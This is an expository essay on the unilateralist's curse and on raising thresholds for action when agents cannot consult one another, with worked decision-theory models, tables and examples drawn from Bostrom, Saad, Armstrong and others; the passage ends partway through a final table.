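# Raising the thresholds for action when one cannot consult others

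## The problem of acting alone and the proposed precaution

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in decision theory and ethics that arises when several people who want the same good outcome can each take a far-reaching step alone. The step then happens too often, because one person who overrates it is enough to bring it about. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and introduced it with an invented case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help researchers build defences against a biological weapon of this kind, but it could also help somebody make one. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the finding at a conference, and the details spread.

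Nobody in the story meant harm, and most of the group judged the matter as well as they could. Their judgement had no effect because refusing to disclose something cannot undo someone else's disclosure. The natural remedy is to talk to the others first and decide together. When an agent cannot do that, the remaining option is to require more confidence that an initiative is good, a higher estimated value, or less exposure to bad outcomes before acting on it.

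### Why the highest estimate decides

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others do. Their model has $N$ agents and an initiative with a true value $V^*$, which measures its contribution to the common good. This value can be positive or negative and does not depend on who carries out the initiative. No agent knows $V^*$, but each has an estimate equal to $V^*$ plus an independent random error. A naive agent acts whenever her estimate is positive.

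Suppose the initiative is bad, so that $V^*$ is below zero. One naive agent acts on it with probability $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is no larger than $x$. The group avoids the mistake only if every member does, so the chance that somebody acts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a lone agent goes wrong about 16% of the time. If there are more agents, each judging just as well, the chance that at least one goes wrong rises to about 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

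In this model, an agent is as likely to underrate an initiative as to overrate it. An agent with a low estimate does nothing, which has no effect if someone else acts, but an agent with a high estimate acts and settles the matter for everyone. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are several agents. If errors follow a bell curve, the largest averages about 1.2 standard deviations above zero among five agents and about 1.5 among ten. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on which a group's pooled judgement improves as the group grows, provided that its members are right more often than wrong and err independently. Pooling lets errors cancel, whereas leaving the decision to the most optimistic member selects the largest error, which tends to increase with the size of the group.

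The idea comes from the winner's curse in auction theory. Several bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate outbids the rest. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much, and overpayment becomes more likely as the number of bidders grows. A rational bidder protects herself through bid shading, which means bidding below her first estimate, at the value she would put on the item if she learned that her bid had won. Raising the threshold for action applies the same correction outside auctions. However, a bidder wants something that is worth the price to her and bears the loss if it is not, while a unilateralist acts for the common good and spreads the loss over everybody.

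### Ten reliable organisations

Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrates the problem with an example in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that may merit moral consideration for their own sake. He imagines ten organisations that share the aim of preventing the mistreatment of such systems. In tricky cases, each has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether an intervention would help. AI companies then announce an architecture more likely than earlier ones to produce systems that matter morally, and each organisation considers whether to turn the subject into a national political issue at once. If they wait, the science will be further along and the resulting policies will probably be better, but may come too late. Waiting is the correct choice in this example, and nine organisations recognise this, but the tenth misjudges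 the case and goes ahead.

If each of the ten organisations is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, the chance that none errs is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At least one therefore errs, and the group fails, about two times in three. If all ten relied on the same briefing and erred only together, the group would fail 10% of the time, like a single organisation. Most real groups presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

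Now suppose that the initiative is good, and that each organisation again has a 90% chance of recognising this. The group misses the benefit only if all ten misjudge, which has a probability of one in ten billion. When a large group of naive agents makes a mistake, it is therefore nearly always by acting when it should not, which is why raising the threshold for action looks attractive.

If any member can instead block the initiative, a bad proposal almost never gets through, but a good one fails 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. When one agent can spoil a joint effort, she should be more cautious about vetoing it. Raising her threshold for joining in would make the problem worse.

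Saad's essay also considers cases between these two rules, in which some small number must act together. If it took two of the ten organisations to launch the campaign, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 65% to about 26%. That is well above the 10% chance if a single organisation decided for all, so an agent who finds one ally still faces the problem.

Saad also points to features of real groups that the simple model leaves out. People tend to overrate their own ideas. More error-prone organisations will act on bad initiatives more often and will probably also carry them out badly, so the value of an initiative does depend on who undertakes it. Agents who are more willing to take risks will also act more often. These features add to the damage, but the curse would arise without them.

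### Fewer errors or a higher bar

One response is to judge better. Saad recommends red teaming, the search for flaws in a favourable assessment before anyone acts on it. He supposes that an organisation's own red team would cut its error rate from 10% to 7%, and that outside critics would cut it further, to 3%. If all ten organisations did both, the chance that none errs would rise from about 35% to about 74%.

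But outside criticism is a form of consultation. Organisations that could not consult would have only their internal checks, and with an error rate of 7% each, the chance that all ten get it right is about 48%. For the group to be as reliable as one member was at the start, each error rate would have to fall to about 1%. Few organisations could expect to reach that rate on a hard question by checking their own work.

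Better judgement can reduce both kinds of error, undertaking bad initiatives and passing up good ones. Raising the threshold does not make the estimates more accurate, so it reduces the first error at the expense of increasing the second. Suppose the ten organisations' estimates follow a bell curve, with good and bad initiatives equally far from zero. If each organisation raises its threshold until it would act on a bad initiative only 3% of the time, the probability that none of them acts on it is again 74%. But each would then act on a good initiative only about 75% of the time, down from 90%.

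With ten independent organisations, a higher threshold means that almost no good initiatives are missed, because the chance that all ten pass over the same one is still only about one in a million. But if an organisation believes it is one of ten when it is the only one able to act, a quarter of all good initiatives are missed, up from a tenth. The number of good initiatives lost to a higher threshold therefore depends on how many others can act, which an isolated agent often does not know.

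In practice, improving judgement and raising the threshold for action overlap. A red team that examines only favourable assessments can only turn a yes into a no, so some of what looks like better judgement is in effect a higher threshold.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity. It holds that an agent who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to undertake or spoil the initiative alone, by as much as would be expected in advance to lift the unilateralist's curse. A policy lifts the curse if the expected surplus or shortage of initiatives would disappear when everyone followed it. The principle applies to a policy across many cases, and even a perfect policy will sometimes stop an agent who was right.

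They describe three routes to compliance:

- *Deliberation:* the agents share their data and reasoning before they settle on an evaluation, in the hope that the disagreement disappears.
- *Adjusting one's beliefs:* each agent corrects her own estimate for the fact that others may see the matter differently, in particular by asking what the initiative would be worth if her choice turned out to be the one that settled it.
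- *Deferring in action:* each agent keeps her opinion but leaves the decision to a law, a vote or a designated member of the group.

Bostrom and colleagues' most extreme example of deference is a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. Height has nothing to do with judgement, but the rule removes the group's bias towards action because the tallest member's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In Saad's case, leaving the choice to any one organisation picked in advance would raise the chance of a correct outcome from 35% to 90%. Such a rule does not correct the chosen person's own errors, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people would accept it.

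### When the others are out of reach

Agents have to communicate to deliberate or vote, and they can't always do so. Consulting others may be too expensive, or take so long that the chance to act passes. The agents may not know who the others are, or they may be bound to secrecy. In the hardest cases, the information itself is dangerous. For example, a scientist in a second laboratory who had found the same airborne virus could not ask others whether to publish without revealing some of the information she was unsure about publishing.

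Talking may also fail to produce agreement. Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree about a project after sharing every relevant fact they can easily communicate. The vaccine scientists were in this position, since the dissenter evidently knew what his colleagues knew. He could still have deferred to them, but the scientist in the second laboratory knows of no majority to defer to and can control only her own standards.

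Saad addresses this predicament directly. For an agent in a unilateralist situation who can consult little or not at all, his essay suggests three measures:

- Demand more confidence than usual that the initiative is positive.
- Demand a higher estimated value than usual.
- Be more averse to risk than usual, for instance about which kinds or levels of risk are reason enough to hold back.

The measures overlap, but each can rule out an initiative that the other two would allow. Suppose an agent requires an estimated value of at least 10 units of benefit and at least an 80% probability that the initiative is good. A project with a 99% chance of gaining 2 and a 1% chance of losing 1 meets her confidence threshold but fails her value threshold, since it is worth about 2 on average. A gamble with a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50 is worth 40 on average but fails on confidence.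 A plan with a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000 is worth 45 on average and passes both tests, so she would reject it only if she were risk-averse and gave extra weight to the large loss.

Saad recommends such caution for only some of the decisions an agent can take alone. He notes that freedom to act unilaterally can do more good than harm when the possible damage is small and easy to reverse, or when the actor bears the costs and everyone shares the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues also find the problem milder for reversible steps, but they warn that undoing a mistake uses resources and that the mistake may do harm before anyone notices it.

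Saad acknowledges the main weakness of his proposal, which is that the three measures offer little guidance on how far above the usual level to set the thresholds. A slight increase may leave most of the danger in place when many others could act, while a very high threshold may make a lone agent give up nearly every good initiative she comes across. It is therefore uncertain whether higher thresholds prevent enough harm to justify the lost benefits, and how an agent who cannot consult the others, or even count them, could work out where to set her own.

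## Requiring a higher estimated value

Demanding a higher estimated value is the easiest of Saad's recommended precautions to analyse exactly, because Bostrom and colleagues already treat each agent's judgement as a number with an error. If we assume how large the errors are and how often good and bad initiatives come up, we can calculate the best threshold. In a group of five, the best shared threshold prevents about four-fifths of the harm that naive agents would do and gives up 7 or 8% of the available benefit, provided all five adopt it. One agent who raises her threshold while the others keep theirs achieves far less.

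### How much harm naive agents do

Here $V$ is the true value, and the same $N$ agents as before estimate it with independent errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that such an error is below $x$, the chance that at least one naive agent acts is $1 - \Phi(-V)^N$. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the published article, that this chance rises towards certainty as the group grows. The only exception is an initiative so bad that no possible error could make it look good, which cannot occur here because normal errors have no upper limit.

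The expected loss from a mistake is its probability multiplied by its size. A group of five naive agents undertakes an initiative worth −0.5 about 84% of the time, one worth −1 about 58% of the time and one worth −2 about 11% of the time, so the expected losses are 0.42, 0.58 and 0.22. The expected loss is greatest when the initiative's value is about one standard deviation of error below zero. In this model, groups rarely undertake much worse initiatives, and the barely negative ones that they almost always undertake do little damage.

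### The best threshold for everyone

The right threshold depends on which initiatives the agents are likely to meet. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the agents' prior for $V$, meaning what they believe before they look at the particular case, is also a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under this prior, good and bad initiatives are equally common, and the errors are about as large as the values the agents are trying to estimate.

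Suppose that every agent acts when her estimate exceeds a threshold $T$. The chance that nobody acts is then $\Phi(T-V)^N$, and the average result over all initiatives is

$$W(T) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} V\,\varphi(V)\,\bigl[1-\Phi(T-V)^N\bigr]\,dV,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve at each point. The shared optimal threshold is the $T$ that makes $W$ largest. At that point a small change in $T$ makes no difference, which gives the condition

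$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} V\,\varphi(V)\,\varphi(T-V)\,\Phi(T-V)^{N-1}\,dV = 0.$$

For an agent whose estimate is exactly $T$, the product $\varphi(V)\varphi(T-V)$ weights each possible true value $V$ by how well it fits both the prior and her estimate. The factor $\Phi(T-V)^{N-1}$ is the probability that all the others have estimates below $T$ and so do not act. If somebody else acts, her own choice changes nothing, so she needs to consider only the case where nobody else does. The threshold is right if she expects the initiative to have zero value in that case.

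A lone agent has no one else's inaction to take into account. Since her errors vary as much as the true values do, she should halve her estimate to get the expected value, so an estimate of 0.6 means an expected value of 0.3. Half of a positive number is still positive, so her best threshold is zero.

With two agents, the condition can be solved almost by hand. Given an estimate of $T$, the true value follows a normal distribution with mean $T/2$ and variance $1/2$. Averaging over that distribution turns the condition into

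$$T\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt 6}\right) = 0.8165\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt 6}\right).$$

The left side reflects the agent's own favourable estimate, and the right side reflects the bad news in the other agent's inaction. The two sides are equal at $T = 0.54$, where both are about 0.32. An agent with an estimate of 0.54 would expect a value of 0.27 on her own evidence, but learning that the other agent's estimate was below 0.54 would reduce that expected value to zero.

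Bostrom and colleagues report thresholds of 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Solving the same condition for larger groups gives about 1.13 for five and 1.5 for ten. The table lists these thresholds next to the average size of the largest error in the group.

| Number of agents | Shared optimal threshold | Average largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
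| 5 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.54 |

The group acts if its highest estimate exceeds the threshold. That estimate is too high by the average largest error, and subtracting this amount removes the bias, which is why the two columns nearly agree. They would agree exactly if the agents treated every value as equally likely before making their estimates.

For five agents with a neutral prior, the best shared threshold is always between about 1.06 and 1.16 times the standard deviation of one agent's error, however widely true values vary. To use this as a rule of thumb, an agent needs to know how wrong people in her position usually are, in whatever units she measures value. If the errors are twice as large, the threshold roughly doubles.

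Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best shared threshold is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by departing from it while the others keep to it. The proof assumes that the agents have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given evidence, and cannot communicate. With everyone else's behaviour fixed, the expected result changes in direct proportion to any change in one agent's behaviour. If all $n$ agents make the same small change, the effect is therefore $n$ times the effect of one agent making it. Since no joint change improves on the best shared threshold, no change by a single agent can improve on it either.

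### What five agents gain and give up

The next table compares five naive agents with five agents who all use a threshold of 1.13. The percentages are the chances that at least one of the five acts. The last column shows how using the threshold changes the expected result.

| True value | Naive agents | Threshold of 1.13 | Change in expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11% | 0.4% | +0.21 |
| −1 | 58% | 8% | +0.50 |
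| −0.5 | 84% | 23% | +0.30 |
| 0 | 97% | 50% | 0 |
| +0.5 | 99.7% | 78% | −0.11 |
| +1 | nearly 100% | 95% | −0.05 |
| +2 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost 0 |

Under the prior, an initiative is as likely to be worth −0.5 as +0.5, so the two rows can be compared directly. The higher threshold avoids a loss of 0.30 on the bad initiative and gives up 0.11 on the good one. For initiatives worth −1 and +1, the loss avoided is ten times the value given up. The difference is this large because a good initiative is lost only if every agent passes it over, as with Saad's ten organisations.

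Over the whole range of values, naive agents undertake 67% of bad initiatives and miss about 0.5% of good ones. With the threshold at 1.13, they undertake 19% of bad initiatives and miss 18% of good ones. Most of the good initiatives they miss are small. One worth 0.25 goes undone about 35% of the time, one worth 1 about 5% of the time, and one worth 2 almost never. Perfect judges, who undertook every good initiative and no bad one, would gain 0.40 on average. Missing good initiatives lowers this gain by 0.03, while the harm from bad initiatives falls from 0.19 to 0.04.

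The group now undertakes about 51% of initiatives, and half of all initiatives are good, so the threshold comes close to lifting the curse in Bostrom and colleagues' sense. The group still makes mistakes, but it undertakes bad initiatives about as often as it passes up good ones.

Raising the thresholds much beyond 1.13 is wasteful because the agents pass up too many good initiatives. If all five raised their thresholds to 2, they would undertake an initiative worth −1 less than 1% of the time, but one worth +1 only 58% of the time. Their average result would be 0.26, which is better than the 0.21 that naive agents achieve but clearly worse than the 0.33 available at 1.13.

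The lost initiatives can look like mistakes to the people who pass them up. An agent in the group of five whose estimate is 1 expects, on her own evidence, a value of 0.5, but under the rule she does nothing. If she is right about the initiative, there is a good chance that one of the other four will have a higher estimate and act. Her action would make a difference only when all four had lower estimates, and in those cases the initiative is slightly harmful on average.

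### Pessimism is a separate reason

An agent may also have reasons to raise its threshold that don't involve other agents. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated. With three options that are all worth zero, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected shortfall is 0.85. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser (2011) quotes a textbook calculation in which the shortfall is about 2 for thirty options.

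The disappointment shrinks if one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, because an error in their simulation understated the disappointment. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation of error apart. The decision-maker then picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, she picks it 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

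The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, except that the highest of several estimates comes from one person judging many options rather than many people judging one. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) describes a version that better fits an agent with a threshold. Someone who adopts an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold will, on average, have overvalued it. Raising the threshold does not prevent this, because a higher threshold still selects estimates with favourable errors.

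Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls high estimates down. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay used boxes of gold coins to show how this can change a decision. One box had an exact label of 50. Nine others had labels that could be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of these was 60. Each of the nine held 45 coins, so anyone who trusted the label of 60 would have got five fewer coins than by choosing the box labelled 50.

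However, an inflated estimate need not lead to a bad decision. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse lies in expecting too much from a choice, which may itself be sound. For example, the initiatives that the lone agent described above undertakes are worth on average half of what she estimated. She is still right to undertake every one with a positive estimate, because correcting a positive estimate under a neutral prior never makes it negative.

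A pessimistic prior can raise the threshold for action. Suppose that initiatives of some kind are worth −0.5 on average. An agent who knows this should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.5, even if nobody else could act. If her errors were twice as large, she should rely less on her estimate and more on the prior, and her threshold would rise to 2. An optimistic prior lowers the threshold. If such initiatives were worth +0.5 on average, a lone agent should go ahead even with an estimate somewhat below zero. A lone agent's threshold can therefore only be as good as her prior, and some readers of Muehlhauser's essay objected that it is often unclear which prior to use.

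When both reasons for caution apply, the best threshold is higher than either reason alone would require, but well below the sum of the two. With errors of the original size, a lone agent needs a threshold of 0.5 if the prior mean is −0.5, and an agent with four others needs 1.13 under a neutral prior. With both the negative prior and the four others, the best shared threshold is about 1.36. If most initiatives of a kind are bad, an agent already expects the others to do nothing, so she learns less from their inaction.

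An agent might also apply the same correction twice. The threshold of 1.13 applies to her raw estimate. If she has already pulled the estimate halfway towards the prior, as Smith and Winkler recommend, the equivalent threshold is about 0.57. If she instead requires the discounted estimate to reach 1.13, she is requiring a raw estimate of 2.26, which is far too strict in a group of five.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adjusts the estimate instead of raising the threshold. Agents who could each start a project should lower their estimates of its benefit, and agents who could each block it should raise them. For a yes-or-no decision, adjusting the estimate is equivalent to adjusting the threshold, since subtracting 1.13 from an estimate and acting if the result is positive is the same as acting if the original estimate is above 1.13.

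### Other ways for the group to decide

Bostrom and colleagues compare the threshold with three rules that five agents could use if they could communicate: leaving the decision to the tallest member, taking a majority vote, or pooling all the estimates and acting if their average is positive. They plot the results for each true value. The last column below averages over the prior, and the other two show the chance that the group acts on an initiative worth −1 or +1.

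| Rule for five agents | Acts at −1 | Acts at +1 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts naively | 58% | nearly 100% | 0.21 |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Shared threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.35 |
| Pooled estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.36 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

The threshold achieves about four-fifths of the improvement that full pooling would bring without any communication between the agents, which is a strong argument for it when communication is slow or dangerous. When communication is easy, the agents can pool to get the rest of the improvement and reduce both kinds of error at once.

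On the average result, a single decider closes about 60% of the gap between naive agents and the threshold, which leaves a noticeable difference, though Bostrom and colleagues describe it as nearly matching the threshold. The single decider also does worse at every true value other than zero, missing more good initiatives and undertaking more bad ones. This is because the highest of five estimates, once the threshold has removed its bias, is more precise than any one estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.67 compared with 1 for a single agent.

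This advantage depends on finely graded estimates. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider agents who see only a green light or a red light, which is right 75% of the time. Every green light is equally favourable, so an agent can be more selective only by acting on some of them at random. If five agents face equally likely gains and losses of 1, each should act on about 43% of green lights, for an average result of 0.21, compared with 0.12 if they act on every green light. Letting only one designated agent follow her light yields 0.25.

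The example supports a caveat in Armstrong's technical report. His proof shows that no agent can improve on the best common strategy by herself, but he notes that the group might do better if its members had different roles. They would have to settle those roles beforehand, either by agreement or by a convention based on something like height. Agents who do not know who the others are cannot do this, so the shared threshold remains the better option for them.

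### What the agents must know

Bostrom and colleagues point out that these results assume all the agents in their example know the prior and the size of the errors, and also know that the errors are independent and that everyone else is using the same strategy. Real agents have different priors, share some of their information and are unsure how many others there are. The model can accommodate these differences but becomes far more complicated.

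They also doubt that people could do the calculation, and note that a real project's value is seldom a single number that can be compared with others. The first doubt is less serious than it looks, because the average largest error gives nearly the same threshold with almost no calculation. The second is harder to answer, because a person who cannot say whether a project is worth 0.5 or 1.5 on any scale cannot tell whether it clears a threshold of 1.13. She may find it more natural to ask how confident she is that the project is good at all.

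If the estimates are biased, the threshold needs a further adjustment. If all five were too optimistic by 0.5, the threshold would have to rise by the same amount, to 1.63. If they were all too pessimistic, the unilateralist's curse might cancel their excessive caution, and raising the threshold would then make matters worse. The working paper mentions this possibility but suggests that it may be rare.

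The model also assumes that an action is final. In his 2016 reply, Armstrong argues that society often has later checks that make individual caution unnecessary. He gives the example of a researcher whose computer screening identifies a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages meant to find such dangers. He thinks this even though many others are doing similar work, which would seem to call for a higher threshold. Passing on a bad drug would lead to some unnecessary testing, while the loss could be serious if everyone rejected a good one.

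He would reserve the correction for cases where such checks are missing or untested: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His example is leaded petrol, introduced in the 1920s. Governments then had little ability to detect or control pollution, so he thinks its designer should have taken much more care. Later checks reduce the losses in the upper half of the five-agent table but not those in the lower half, so the threshold should be lower when the checks are better.

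### When only one agent raises her threshold

The largest gap between the model and the situation of an isolated agent is that she controls only her own threshold. Suppose that one of five agents raises hers to 1.13 and the other four remain naive. At $V = -1$, the chance that somebody acts is

$$1 - \Phi(1)^4\,\Phi(2.13) \approx 51\%.$$

It was 58% before, and it would be 8% if all five had raised their thresholds. The average result improves from 0.21 to 0.23, about a sixth of what the whole group could gain. Her restraint also loses little, since four naive agents will almost certainly undertake any substantial good initiative without her.

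By the same arithmetic, if four agents use the threshold and the fifth acts on any positive estimate, the chance that someone will undertake an initiative worth −1 is 21%, compared with 8% if all five use it. A norm of caution therefore loses much of its value if even one person who can act does not know about it or does not accept it.

The threshold of 1.13 is also wrong for someone surrounded by naive agents. It applies when the others might be staying idle despite moderately favourable estimates. If naive agents do nothing, they must all have judged the initiative to be bad, so an agent who sees them do nothing should require an even higher estimate before acting.

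## Requiring greater confidence

To follow Saad's advice to demand more confidence than usual, an agent needs only a probability that the project is good and a rough idea of how the possible loss compares with the possible gain. In a simple game with equal stakes, five players who cannot communicate do best if each acts only when at least 82% sure, whereas a lone player needs to be only 50% sure. This precaution can fail because each agent compares the threshold with the confidence she feels, which may be far higher than her evidence justifies.

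### The break-even probability

Suppose that an initiative gains $G$ if it is good and loses $L$ if it is bad, and that doing nothing changes nothing. If $p$ is the probability that it is good, acting is worth $pG - (1-p)L$ on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If the gain is 100 and the loss is 300, the break-even probability is 75%. An agent who is 80% sure can expect to gain 20, and one who is 70% sure can expect to lose 20. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so the agent doesn't need a unit for measuring either.

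The usual level of confidence therefore varies with the ratio of gain to loss. If the gain is ten times the loss, the break-even confidence is about 9%, and if the loss is ten times the gain, it is about 91%. An agent who always required 80% would be too strict in the first case and too lenient in the second, even if nobody else could act. The formula also treats the bad outcome as a single known loss, which poorly describes an initiative with a small chance of disaster.

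Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, apply the same rule to software that coordinates a team and has to infer what its members want or understand. They score a correct inference as 1 and a wrong one as $\ell$, which is negative if acting on it does damage. With accuracy $a$, the average benefit of acting is $a + (1-a)\ell$, so when $\ell$ is negative, acting does more good than harm on average only if $a$ exceeds $|\ell|/(1+|\ell|)$. This is the formula above with the gain set to 1.

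The rule was tested in simulations of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which a team that loses all its lives scores zero. The break-even accuracy was 62.1% when the team had five lives and 84.5% when it had one. The inferences were no harder with one life, but mistakes did more damage. These figures are averages over many inferences, whereas an agent with a confidence threshold judges one case at a time.

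Beaumaster and Schrater also give an example where the break-even probability is low. Players of Diplomacy, a negotiation game, correctly judged whether messages they received were lies 91.4% of the time. If they had trusted every message, they would have been right 94.9% of the time. Acting on a suspicion was therefore worthwhile only if believing a lie was more than six times as bad as making a false accusation. This implies that only about one suspicion in seven was correct.

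### The two-box game

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, used scenarios and economic games to study unilateral decisions, and found that people usually act too readily. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, reproduces one of the games as a computer model. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player imposes B. Each player receives a private signal that points to one of the boxes. The signal's strength is the probability that it is right, which can be anything from just over 50% to 100%. Before seeing her signal, each player commits to a confidence threshold, and she imposes B if her signal points to B with at least that strength.

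A lone player should simply follow her signal, so her threshold is 50%. To find the best threshold $t$ for $N$ players, suppose that all strengths are equally likely and the signals are independent. If the reward is in A, the probability that a given player wrongly imposes B is

$$\int_t^1 2(1-s)\,ds = (1-t)^2.$$

If the reward is in B, she rightly imposes B with probability $1-t^2$. She therefore stays silent with probability $t(2-t)$ when the reward is in A and $t^2$ when it is in B, so her silence is $(2-t)/t$ times as likely in the first case.

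As with the value threshold, a player's choice matters only in the decisive case, when all the others are silent. If her signal points to B with strength exactly $t$, her own evidence gives odds of $t/(1-t)$ in favour of B. The silence of the other $N-1$ players is evidence for A, and at the shared optimal threshold the two balance:

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \left(\frac{2-t}{t}\right)^{N-1}.$$

For two players this reduces to $t^2 = (2-t)(1-t)$, so $t$ is two-thirds. With five players, a signal at the threshold gives odds of about 4.4 to 1 for B. Each other player's silence multiplies those odds by 0.69, so four silences bring them to even. Maximising the group's chance of opening the right box gives the same equation.

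| Players | Shared optimal threshold | Naive players open the right box | Players using the threshold open the right box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 70% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 62% | 86% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% | 89% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% | 96% |

The thresholds in Baldava's model come from a curve fitted to Lewis and colleagues' figures and are within about one percentage point of those figures.

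When the reward is in A, five naive players wrongly open B 76% of the time, but they almost never miss a reward in B. Five players using the 82% threshold wrongly open B 16% of the time and miss a reward in B 13% of the time. The 82% figure assumes that everyone uses the threshold. If the other four were naive, each one's decision not to open B would divide the odds that the reward is there by three, and a player would need odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99% confidence, before opening B.

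Unequal stakes multiply the right-hand side of the equation by $L/G$. If a wrong imposition does three times as much harm as a right one does good, a lone player's threshold rises from 50% to 75%, but the threshold for five players rises only from 82% to 88%. As with the value threshold, two reasons for caution together raise the threshold by less than the sum of the increases each would cause alone.

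### When nobody can be nearly certain

Fifty players do well in this game because signals can be almost perfectly reliable. If the reward is in B, at least one player will probably have a signal strong enough to justify acting. People rarely have evidence that reliable when they make real decisions.

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works through a less favourable case, adapting Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of jury voting. Several scientists are considering whether to publish a risky paper, and each has an equally reliable impression of it, either favourable or unfavourable. If the others would publish on any favourable impression, a scientist in the decisive case can infer that they all had unfavourable ones, so she should stay silent even if her own is favourable. But the others can reason the same way. If they would stay silent whatever they thought, she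 learns nothing from their silence, and she should trust her own favourable impression and publish.

In the two-box game, players avoid this loop by acting on strong signals and ignoring weak ones. The scientists can't do that, so in the essay's solution they randomise whether to publish when their impression is favourable, like the agents who saw only a green or red light. With fifteen scientists, equal stakes and impressions that are right 75% of the time, each scientist should publish about 15% of the time when her impression is favourable. Together they still publish a harmful paper 43% of the time and miss a beneficial one 18% of the time. However large the group, it errs about 31% of the time on average, compared with 25% for one scientist who follows her own impression.

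Requiring more confidence in this setting mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. In a very large group, raising the break-even probability from 50% to 70% cuts the chance of publishing a harmful paper from 42% to 12%, but it raises the chance of missing a beneficial one from 19% to 69%. At 75% nobody publishes, because no scientist can be more than 75% sure on her own evidence.

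### When agents share their errors

These calculations also assume that one agent's errors are independent of another's. As with Saad's ten organisations, shared errors make a bad initiative less likely to go ahead, but make it more likely that everyone passes over a good one. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate both effects with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. When the beliefs are always wrong together rather than independently, the failure rate falls from 36% to 20% if either mistake is enough to cause a failure, but rises from 4% to 20% if failure requires both.

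Both effects make the best threshold lower than the one calculated by assuming independent signals. If all five players in the two-box game saw the same signal, each would learn nothing from the others' silence, and the best threshold would again be 50%.

The effect can be large even among skilled people. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed data from the Good Judgment Project, in which 6,608 forecasters predicted the answers to 497 questions. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Forecasters who could see each other's predictions also shared more errors than forecasters on different teams. This doesn't show that seeing the predictions caused the shared errors, because the project may not have assigned people to teams at random.

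### Limiting false alarms

Statisticians face a similar problem when they run many tests, because each test adds another chance of finding an effect where there is none. According to Surf Wiki's *Šidák correction*, the statistician Zbyněk Šidák published a remedy in 1967. To keep the chance of any false alarm across $m$ independent tests at $\alpha$, each test may have a false-alarm rate of

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}.$$

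If the overall chance of a false positive across five tests must stay within 5%, each test can have a chance of about 1%. This correction is stricter than necessary if the tests tend to produce false positives together.

In the two-box game, the correction limits the chance that the group opens B when the reward is in A. A player with threshold $t$ has a false-alarm rate of $(1-t)^2$, so if each of five players is allowed a 1% rate, each needs a threshold of about 90%. The table compares this rule with the shared optimal threshold.

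| Players | Optimal threshold | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Rewards in B missed at the optimum | Rewards in B missed under the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 78% | 25% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 84% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 82% | 90% | 13% | 34% |
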